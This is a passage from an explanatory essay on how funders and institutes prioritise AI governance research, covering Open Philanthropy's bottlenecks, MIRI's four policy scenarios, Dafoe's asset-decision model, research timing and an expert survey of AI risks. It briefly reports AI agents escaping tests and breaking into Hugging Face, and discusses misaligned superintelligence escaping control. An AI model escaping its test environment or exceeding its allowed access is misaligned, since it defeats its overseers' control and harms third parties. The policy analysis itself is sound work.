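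An engineer could start work on the last step without a view on extinction. A funder can use the chain to see why the work might matter and where the reasoning could fail. For example, Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms may reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous AI, which would weaken step 4.

A longer chain is more likely to contain an unsound link. If each of the five links has an independent 80% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are is about 33%. The research could still be worthwhile, because a one-in-three chance of a large benefit may be better than a certain small one. The same measurements might also help governments that never agree to a halt.

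### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy. The funder had been making such grants since about 2015 and had struggled to find enough good ones to spend money as fast as it wanted. Muehlhauser blamed three bottlenecks:

- Very few people shared the funder's longtermist outlook. He put the number at a few thousand worldwide, of whom only a small fraction had the skills and interest to work on AI governance.
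- Nobody knew which intermediate goals would do the most good, or even which would do more good than harm.
- It was hard to define research projects that would clarify these goals if the people doing the research were not longtermists themselves, because people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they care about.

These bottlenecks made each other worse. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most of the grants already went to people who were not longtermists. With clear intermediate goals, the funder could have supported many more such people, since someone can improve chip monitoring without sharing the funder's reasons for wanting it. But finding those goals required either longtermists, who were scarce, or well-defined projects for other researchers, which were hard to design.

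Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field and found very little consensus on which were even net positive. They also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether faster AI progress would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the number of experienced people had grown, and with it the number of opinions. Reaching clarity also seemed harder than in biosecurity, another area the funder supported.

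A funder can have strategic clarity without consensus, and Muehlhauser did not think funders had to wait for everyone to agree. But he took the disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard to settle with evidence.

Doubt about whether a goal is net positive is worse than doubt about how much good it does. The weights in the earlier examples were never below zero, so the worst a grant could do was waste money. Suppose a goal has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 6 − 4, or 2 units. If a funder could learn in advance whether the goal was good or harmful, it would pursue the goal only if it was good, and the expected value would rise to 6. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 4 units, twice the expected value of pursuing the goal without it.

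In the meantime, Open Philanthropy funded research of this kind and work towards the few goals it considered clearly good, such as raising awareness of how hard it is to be sure a complex AI system is safe and secure. It also invested in people who might be useful later.

### Had anyone really tried?

Muehlhauser cautioned that several people, including himself, had tried to gain strategic clarity, with little to show for it. A commenter who had helped governments to make long-term decisions was surprised by this and thought that hardly anyone had tried. The commenter gave three reasons:

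- Published longtermist research contained good forecasts but few of the basic steps in setting goals, such as a list of plausible intermediate goals or an exercise to build consensus around them.
- People at several institutes, including GovAI, had said that nobody was doing this sort of policy research, or that it was another organisation's job.
- The commenter had found it fairly easy to identify goals that seemed good for the long run.

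The commenter had expected methods that planners use in other fields. In *scenario planning*, people test a strategy against several futures. In *assumption-based planning*, they list what a plan takes for granted and look for the assumptions most likely to fail. In a *tabletop exercise*, participants play the decision-makers in an imaginary crisis and see where their plans fail.

The commenter's example of an easy goal was that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions at a critical time. One policy that would serve this goal is to set clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI systems. The commenter doubted that longtermists would object to the goal or the policy.

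Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of this work had been done over the years, though not much at any one time, and that it was not public. It had usually failed to convince people who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. Some people thought that even making governments smarter about AI could do harm, while others thought it would not matter much.

The commenter was still surprised, and wanted to see more of this work in public. Outsiders could not judge whether the private attempts had used the methods the commenter had in mind, or used them well. Failing to persuade people is also weak evidence that the work was bad, since good work would also fail to persuade stubborn readers. But Muehlhauser's reply weakens the commenter's third reason. Finding a sensible-sounding goal is easy, but a funder with limited money also has to know whether it is better than the alternatives.

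More of this work is now public. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has surveyed people in the field about intermediate goals, and Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends one of the methods the commenter named. Convergence Analysis starts from much the same diagnosis as Muehlhauser, arguing that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting produces reliable predictions, so the field lacks the strategic clarity to choose between intermediate options.

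### What the same funder supports today

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and now spends far more on AI. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

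The funder's priorities now include speed, larger grants and the creation of new organisations. One team focuses on the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the others each cover a theme and hedge across different arrival dates. The funder now says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, whereas Muehlhauser complained of a shortage of grants worth making. But the spending figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so they do not show that choosing goals in governance has become easier.

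The funder's call for governance proposals still covers a wide range of work. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* listed six subject areas: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Strategic analysis can include research on which goals to pursue. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* shows that the call was open again until January 2026.

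In July 2026, Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, took over the funder's work on US AI policy, leaving Muehlhauser's team to concentrate on AI governance and international policy. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney argues that almost every policy goal depends on wiser and more capable institutions. This is close to the goal the commenter proposed in 2021, so the appointment puts someone with a similar view in charge of a large budget.

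### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher's agenda is an unusually complete attempt to derive research priorities from a goal. Speaking for their team and not for MIRI as a whole, they describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate each on four risks: people losing control of AI, someone misusing it, great powers going to war over it, and a harmful regime or set of values becoming permanent.

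| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them together | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Mid | Mid |
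| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold AI back by threatening to disrupt each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher favour the halt mainly because they expect superintelligence to escape human control unless researchers first solve problems that could take decades. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be just as deadly whichever country won the race to build it. They think the Off Switch should also appeal to people who doubt this, because a government that can monitor and restrict AI could use the same powers against terrorists.

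They also explain what is wrong with the other three scenarios. A National Project could fail in seven ways, including losing its lead over China and being used by its own leaders to seize power. They do not think Light-Touch can last, because governments will step in once private AI affects national security. Threat of Sabotage is stable only while each state can see what its rivals are doing and disrupt it in time.

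The ratings are the team's own judgements, and the low figures for the halt apply only if it works. Barnett and Scher list its difficulty as a separate drawback, and accept that it would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. A halt would give people more time but wouldn't settle how they should use it. Someone could therefore accept every rating in the table and still prefer to work on another scenario because they think a halt has almost no chance of happening.

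Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions under these scenarios. Those for the Off Switch, for example, cover its design and then three stages of a halt: dealing with an immediate danger, a pause of months or years, and a longer moratorium. A separate group covers trends that matter in several scenarios, such as the cost of running AI systems. Barnett and Scher mark some questions as better suited to governments or AI companies, and others as too early to answer. They star those they consider especially important, which with their sub-questions make up about 40% of the projects. Many of the questions are still a step or two away from a project someone could start.

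### How a question's priority depends on the scenario

Barnett and Scher show which scenarios each of 18 starred questions would help with. Two of these questions have almost opposite patterns.

| Question | Off Switch and Halt | US National Project | Light-Touch | Threat of Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can governments monitor the chips they know about? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which safety research should people prepare for AI systems to carry out? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

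Monitoring is essential to a halt, because without it countries will not trust one another to stop. States that threaten sabotage can also use monitoring to see when a rival is getting too far ahead. In the Light-Touch scenario, governments have no agreement to enforce.

The question about safety research matters most when AI progress is fast. If AI systems start doing research within a racing project, human experts may have little time to tell them what to work on, so it helps to prepare a list of well-defined projects in advance. A halt removes most of that urgency. Someone who plans only for a halt would therefore put monitoring near the top and preparing research for AI systems near the bottom. Someone who expects Light-Touch to continue would do the reverse, and could hire different people as a result, even if the two agreed about every technical fact.

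A change of scenario can change the answer to a question as well as its priority. In most scenarios, AI companies should protect their systems from theft as well as they can. Under Threat of Sabotage, Barnett and Scher think fairly weak security may be useful because it lets rivals watch and disrupt each other's projects, though it would still have to keep out terrorists. An institute that spent years helping companies achieve perfect security could therefore make this scenario less stable.

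### When working back from a goal succeeds

The method ranks areas well when people agree on the goal and know roughly how to reach it. Suppose several governments have signed a treaty that limits the use of AI chips. They have to locate the chips, check what the chips are used for and respond to violations. If they can already locate the chips but cannot tell what the chips are used for, research on that problem comes first. The governments can decide this without comparing that research with labour economics or scoring its importance from one to five.

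Working backwards can also reveal areas missing from existing lists. Barnett and Scher ask what governments could do if controlling chips and keeping AI systems secure were not enough to sustain a halt, and say there has been very little work on this. One possibility is to influence where experts work, and they mention programmes that gave former Soviet scientists reasons not to work on nuclear technology. A survey asking people to rate existing areas could easily miss this area, because the need for it becomes clear only when someone imagines the main plan failing.

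The method's main weakness is that it gives almost no weight to concerns unrelated to the chosen goal. People who worry about concentrated markets study antitrust as a subject in its own right, but in Barnett and Scher's agenda it comes up as a possible obstacle to companies that want to cooperate on safety. Job disruption appears mainly as something that a long moratorium would give society time to adapt to, and few of the agenda's 400 questions would suit a labour economist.

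These low weights follow from the choice of path, not from any finding by Barnett and Scher that labour markets are unimportant. If the path is wrong, the weights may be wrong too.

A funder can also limit a programme to one goal without claiming that everything else is worthless. Coefficient Giving excludes work from its governance call if it is unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. An applicant who studies wages would get no funding from this programme, but could apply to the separate one on global health and wellbeing. Excluded work is at greater risk when a whole field adopts a single path, because there may be no other programme to fund it.

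Barnett and Scher reduce this danger by listing the assumptions that, if wrong, would change their plans. They assume, among other things, that a halt is politically and technically feasible, that alignment is hard, and that defensive technology will often fail to keep up with weapons. Readers who reject an assumption can use the list to see how much of the agenda still applies. If alignment turned out to be easy, for example, the case for a moratorium of several decades would be much weaker, but governments might still want to monitor chips to prevent misuse.

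### Looking for goals that help in most scenarios

People who cannot agree on a path can instead look for robust goals, which help in most scenarios. Scenario planning is one way to find them. Planners choose the main uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how well governments cooperate, and combine them into scenarios. Convergence Analysis notes that people can reason through a few scenarios directly but need more complicated methods for many. Five uncertainties with three possible values each already produce 243 combinations.

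The table compares three goals across Barnett and Scher's scenarios. The figures are invented units of good, with a negative number for harm.

| Goal | Off Switch and Halt | US National Project | Light-Touch | Threat of Sabotage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip monitoring | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Emergency response plans | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Near-perfect security | 4 | 6 | 5 | −6 | 2.25 |

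Someone working back from a halt would choose chip monitoring, while someone looking for robustness would choose emergency plans because they help in all four scenarios. If the scenarios are equally likely, chip monitoring does the most good on average. But if the Off Switch scenario has less than a 12.5% chance and the other three are equally likely, emergency plans do more. The choice between working back from a goal and looking for robustness therefore depends partly on how likely people think their preferred path is.

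The weakness of robust goals is that they tend to be vague. Making governments better informed about AI would help in nearly any future, but some of Muehlhauser's colleagues doubted that it would determine any outcomes. A goal that everyone can support may also attract more funders, which would make it less neglected.

A research question can be useful in every scenario even when the related goal is not. Near-perfect security would do harm in one of the table's four scenarios, but finding out how much security AI companies should have is useful in all of them. Six of Barnett and Scher's 18 starred questions are at least moderately helpful in every scenario. They concern trends in the computing power that advanced AI requires, forecasts of what AI will be able to do, emergency planning, the protection of algorithms, the size of the US lead, and ways to build a shared understanding of the risks.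 A funder who is unsure which scenario to expect could start with these six, unless others have already covered them.

Robustness also depends on which scenarios the planner lists. In all four of Barnett and Scher's scenarios, AI becomes dangerous enough that governments fear for their survival. None describes the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the planner added gradual change as a fifth scenario, measuring the US lead might look less useful, and there would be plenty of useful work for the labour economist.

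## Written answers, trained people and the timing of research

Research produces written answers, but also people who understand a subject and know the officials who deal with it. These people may still be useful when their papers are out of date. An area's priority therefore depends on whether a funder wants answers or trained people, and on when someone will need them. Funders who work back from a goal tend to judge an area by how useful its answers would be, because this method produces a list of research questions.

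### From research to decisions

In Dafoe's *asset-decision model*, research creates assets that later help someone make an important decision well. That person might be a chief executive, an activist, a general or a head of state. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared view of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections that make others listen to those advisers.

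Under the *product model*, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. Dafoe's example is research on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone could see in advance what the product would be and why people would want it. He thinks this model stays popular partly because researchers have to tell funders concretely what a grant will produce, and because their careers depend on publications.

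Under the *field-building model*, research is valuable mainly for its effects on the field. It draws experts from other disciplines into work on AI, makes existing researchers more competent, and gives thoughtful people authority. Institutes also train junior researchers, identify talent, and place people in jobs.

Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. For technical AI safety, he thinks the written product's share is larger but still less than half. Both figures are guesses, given without calculations. As the head of an institute that trained researchers, he was well placed to see this value but also had reason to overrate it.

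Dafoe's guess is more useful for choosing which questions to work on than for dividing money between papers and courses. Even if it is right, 80% of a budget need not go to training courses, because people learn a subject largely by trying to answer questions about it. Dafoe thinks the best way to build the field may still be to aim for good papers. He compares this with basic science, where governments award grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending by the skills, networks and businesses that come out of it.

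### The attempt to control nuclear weapons

Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. In 1913, H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and some of their political consequences, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee a dangerous arms race. But when governments discussed control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that nobody could have predicted in 1913, such as disputes over Eastern Europe, espionage, the structure of the United Nations and the technical steps in making a bomb.

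It also depended on individuals. Dafoe thinks the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost stopped it. He had also helped convince American leaders that their monopoly on the bomb would last a long time. He was wrong, but few people could contradict him because he controlled the information about weapons and uranium supplies. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted the plan and argued for it badly.

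Dafoe expects the control of AI to be at least as unpredictable. He thinks any blueprint written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail", although trying to write one teaches people about the problem. He wants experts on many global issues who can adapt what they know to the situation and who already have the trust of the people in power.

One historical case cannot support a figure of 80%, and this one partly favours the product model, since Wells's contribution was a written work. Bush and Oppenheimer had expertise and access, but the United States and the Soviet Union still failed to agree. The case is good evidence that detailed plans go out of date, but weaker evidence that trained people succeed where plans fail.

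### How the choice of model reorders areas

Suppose a funder can support one more researcher in any of three areas, and separately estimates the value of the papers and of the expertise. The figures are invented.

| Area | Value of the papers | Value of the expertise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management in AI companies | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Labour and the economy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Crisis stability | 1 | 8 | 9 |

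Crisis stability would move from last place to first if a funder counted the expertise researchers gain as well as the papers they write. On papers alone, risk management would come first. Papers on how AI affects nuclear crises may date quickly as sensors and weapons change, but the people who write them will have learned how deterrence and nuclear command work, and may have met the officials who would manage a crisis.

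Expertise is more valuable when the decision will depend on details that nobody can know yet, and when decision-makers rely on advisers they know personally. It is less valuable if outsiders could acquire it quickly. For example, training one more specialist now would add little if a hundred deterrence scholars could each learn enough about AI in three months.

The field-building model is also easy to abuse, because every project trains somebody. An institute whose papers nobody reads can always claim to be building expertise. A funder can check this claim by asking where the institute's former staff work now and whether officials consult them.

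### Areas where someone now needs a text

Dafoe adds that the product model becomes more appropriate as a governance problem becomes clearer and more urgent and needs a written solution. His extreme example is drafting a constitution for an important new institution. Even then, he thinks the drafters' unwritten knowledge would be critical.

The EU has reached this stage with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler discusses in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first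 requests for information*.

In November, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests. The best-known case was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and still had no overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

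The EU's AI Act may not cover these escapes. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so experts quoted in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* think it does not apply. A Commission official argues that it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. A careful legal analysis would find readers immediately.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an example of the kind of text now in demand. It interprets the wording and purpose of one commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, on who inside a company is responsible for managing severe risks. It then compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist covering four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the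 work, and providing assurance that it is sound.

Demand from the United States and China is less definite. In September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House's announcement called the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing's called it "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

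After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person switched the system on. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi Jinping said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

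The table lists texts that are usable now. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, covers the template for assessing effects on rights and the open letter on verification. The source for the guidelines on intimate images is The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

| Subject | Useful text | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management in AI companies | Guidance on other commitments in the EU code | Enforcement has begun |
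| Incident reporting | Analysis of whether EU law covers escapes during tests | The Commission is questioning companies now |
| Effects on fundamental rights | Comments on a draft template for organisations that use high-risk AI | By 15 January 2027 |
| AI-generated intimate images | Comments on draft guidelines for the EU's new bans | By 8 January 2027 |
| Verification | Ways to check what companies report about computing power and test results | No date, but an open letter has asked EU leaders for this capacity |
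| Crisis stability | A definition of human involvement in military decisions, with scenarios | No date, but another Trump–Xi meeting is expected in December |

None of these texts covers wages or the resilience of totalitarian states, so field-building is still the main reason to research those subjects. Research on crisis stability now fits the product model somewhat better, although neither government is known to have asked outsiders for a definition.

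One more researcher may add little even when there is a deadline, because companies and their lawyers have strong reasons to comment on EU drafts themselves. Most people who can write a good comment by January already know the AI Act, so even these comments depend on earlier training.

### Lead times and closing windows

*Lead time* is the time between starting work and having something usable. A *window* is the period in which a decision is still open to influence. The latest useful start is the date the window closes minus the lead time. If a comment on the rights template takes four weeks to write, an institute has to begin by 18 December. If it first needs six months to hire a lawyer, it has already missed the window.

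Governments misjudge lead times too. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready.

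A funder should compare how much value each project would lose by waiting, as well as how much each is worth. Suppose an institute has one researcher and two projects that take a year each. Project A is worth 10 units this year and 9 next year. Project B is worth 4 this year and nothing next year, because a consultation will have closed. The institute should start with B, even though it is worth less, because that order gives 4 + 9 = 13 units in total, while starting with A gives only 10.

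This reasoning fails if new deadlines keep arriving. An institute that meets a four-unit deadline every year earns 12 units in three years and never starts A, the larger project. It would do better to meet one deadline and then do A, even if it misses some consultations.

### What can wait for more capable AI

Some research may not be worth doing now because future AI systems could do it faster and better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a strong version of this idea, which holds that alignment is the only problem to work on before an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while people could ask an aligned one to solve the other problems.

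MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a manual search for new drugs today matters only until then. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences to arrive late, so they see limited value in preparing for them now. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

They give four main reasons why other problems cannot wait:

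- **Problems that arrive before the help.** A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The more capable systems that come later might then belong to that group.
- **Precedents.** Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones they build later. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
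- **Time lags.** Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve terms of several years, and people need time to learn a subject. Superintelligence may not speed these up much.
- **Ignorance about who will win.** The United States and China could agree to share power and benefits while neither knows which will develop superintelligence first. Afterwards, the winner would have little reason to share.

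The last reason depends on how much each side values a larger share. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of getting all of them yield the same amount on average. But if value grows with the square root of resources, and all the resources are worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20, so a country with a 20% chance of winning should prefer the deal. A government that cares only about total victory should prefer the gamble.

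These reasons usually apply to parts of a subarea rather than all of it. Applied to four subareas, they suggest a division like this:

| Subarea | Start now | Could wait |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Negotiate inspectors' access, and build and test sensors | Improve the analysis of what the sensors record |
| Crisis stability | Train officials and agree how to use an incident channel | Run large numbers of simulated crises |
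| Labour and the economy | Record which firms use AI and for what | Analyse the records |
| Forms of government | Put legal limits on how governments use AI | Compare how such limits work across many countries |

In each row, the work to start now depends on other people's consent, physical construction, or information that will be lost if nobody records it. The work that could wait is mostly reading and calculation.

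### Objections to preparing early

If norms last for sixty years, people who set them before they understand the technology may lock in a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, since they propose delaying settlement missions beyond the Solar System until society has had more time to think, with AI's help. This suggests that researchers should favour agreements that keep options open over those that settle a question for good.

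The proposed deal between rivals also needs someone to enforce it. A country that developed superintelligence could break its promise, and its rivals might be unable to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse say such a deal is possible in principle but that making commitments credible would be very challenging. Their argument is therefore also a reason to work on verification and enforcement first.

A broader objection is that the intelligence explosion may not happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade, but the evidence is incomplete. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that much depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems have fully automated AI research, progress would speed up if *r* is above 1, but if it is below 1, progress would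 fade because new ideas get harder to find. Estimates from three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

But there may well be other bottlenecks. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If their experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the experiments must grow this way. Training a new system can also take three months or more, which might limit the pace of progress however good the ideas are.

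MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation would waste few resources if it turned out to be unnecessary. That may be true of an emergency plan, but a researcher who spends five years on space law cannot spend those years on labour markets. If change is gradual, there will be no sudden supply of cheap research done by AI, which weakens both the case for deferring work until it arrives and the case for hurrying to act before then.

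### Short forecasts and long forecasts

Forecasts of how soon AI will transform society also affect the choice between training people and answering research questions. Suppose a funder can pay for either a study or a training programme, and expects one decisive choice about AI. The study is worth 8 units now, and its value halves every two years. The programme is worth nothing for the first three years, while people are learning, and 3 units after that.

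If the choice comes in two years, the study is worth 4 units and the programme nothing. If it comes in ten years, the study is worth 0.25 and the programme 3. A funder who is unsure which date is right should pay for the study if the chance of the earlier date is above about 41%. In practice, the two options differ less than these figures suggest, because writing the study also trains its author.

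Chan and colleagues report some tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI systems complete AI research projects that take people months, but Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. These forecasts are about different events, and both could be right if AI research speeds up long before most of the economy changes. A funder should therefore ask when a particular decision will be made, which may be well before or after advanced AI arrives.

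Someone with a short forecast can still invest in people, but should choose those who need little training. A former weapons inspector might learn enough about data centres in six months, while a new undergraduate would need several years. Over several decades, many of the people trained today will retire or change careers, so textbooks, degree programmes and people who can teach become more valuable because they help train replacements.

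### If AI systems do the research

AI may also change what researchers are needed for. If an AI system can write a competent report in an hour, a funder has less reason to pay a person to spend three months writing one. Judgement about which reports to ask for, and whether to believe them, might then become the scarce resource.

The most striking figures come from AI companies' reports on their own work. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. It also says that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, cite both figures. A company can measure its own AI use better than outsiders can, but it also chooses what to count and benefits from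 appearing to be ahead.

Other evidence is more mixed. An automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review by outside reviewers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops usually have lower standards than the conference itself. Whitfill and colleagues, whom Chan and colleagues cite, found that many AI-written code changes that pass a standard test would not be accepted into the software they were meant to fix. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, which is also evidence against the strongest claims.

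None of these results measures governance research. AI research is unusually easy to automate because it is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success. An AI agent can change a program, run it and see whether it works, but treaties can't be tested repeatedly in this way. It is therefore risky to infer from the 26% figure that AI could soon do a quarter of the work on crisis stability.

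AI can already do parts of governance research, though. Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to sort thousands of papers, which would have taken people months. Suppose a study takes 100 hours, 60 on reading and drafting and 40 on interviews and checking. If AI makes the reading and drafting ten times faster, the study takes 46 hours. A researcher can then do just over twice as many studies, and spends almost 90% of the time on interviews and checking. Even if the reading and drafting took no time, the researcher could do only two and a half times as many studies as before.

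Some kinds of judgement may also become easier to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI systems are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect later systems to improve on human judgement even in politics and ethics, but think officials may be slow to use such advice because of procurement and privacy rules or because they don't trust it. An adviser whom a minister already trusts could therefore remain valuable even if an AI system gives better answers.

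A funder who expects this should shift money from surveys of existing laws and literature to work that depends on private data, physical tests or personal trust. Verification depends on all three. Barnett and Scher want people to prepare questions for AI systems in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree, and also recommend collecting specialised data now. For example, a labour economist could persuade companies to share records of how their staff use AI, even if the economist never analyses the records personally.

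## What expert surveys and rankings show

Most of the calculations so far need figures that nobody can look up, such as how much an area matters or how much another year of work would achieve. An institute that cannot estimate these itself can ask experts in the areas. Researchers have run several surveys of this kind since 2022. The four below asked about risks, technical research, goals and company practices rather than the subareas of AI governance, so anyone choosing a subarea first has to work out what the answers imply for it.

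### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The largest of the four is a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds. Experts answer separately and anonymously, then see how the group answered and why, and may revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague. The later rounds let people correct answers based on a misread definition, so any disagreement left at the end is more likely to be real.

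*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes three survey rounds in September, October and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team works at MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey covered 24 risks from an MIT database that merges 74 earlier lists, ranging from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

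For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios covering the five years to 2030. In *business as usual*, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

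Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
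|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations.

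The top five are almost tied on severity, with 0.05 of a point between first and fifth. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but even the highest and lowest intervals in the table overlap. These intervals measure how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far all the experts might be wrong in the same direction.

### How far the experts agreed

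The averages hide sharp disagreement among the experts. Estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial" (up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses), but the experts differed widely on how many points to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI and power centralisation, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past losses offer some guidance.

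In a separate question, all the experts could name up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 27%, power centralisation by 24% and large-scale disinformation by 22%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have had 12.5%. This suggests some agreement, but nearly three quarters of the experts left out even the most popular choice.

Some experts changed their minds between rounds. One had rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems, but changed the rating to "highly vulnerable" after reading other people's comments. Others read the comments and kept their unusual answers.

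It is hard to know how much the discussion improved the estimates. To save time, the organisers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so leaving an answer unchanged took no effort. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If experts with unusual views dropped out more often, the remaining answers would have moved closer together even if nobody had changed their mind.

### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

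A million deaths, a loss of $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy all count as catastrophes in the study, though they may not be equally bad. Saeri and colleagues concede, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

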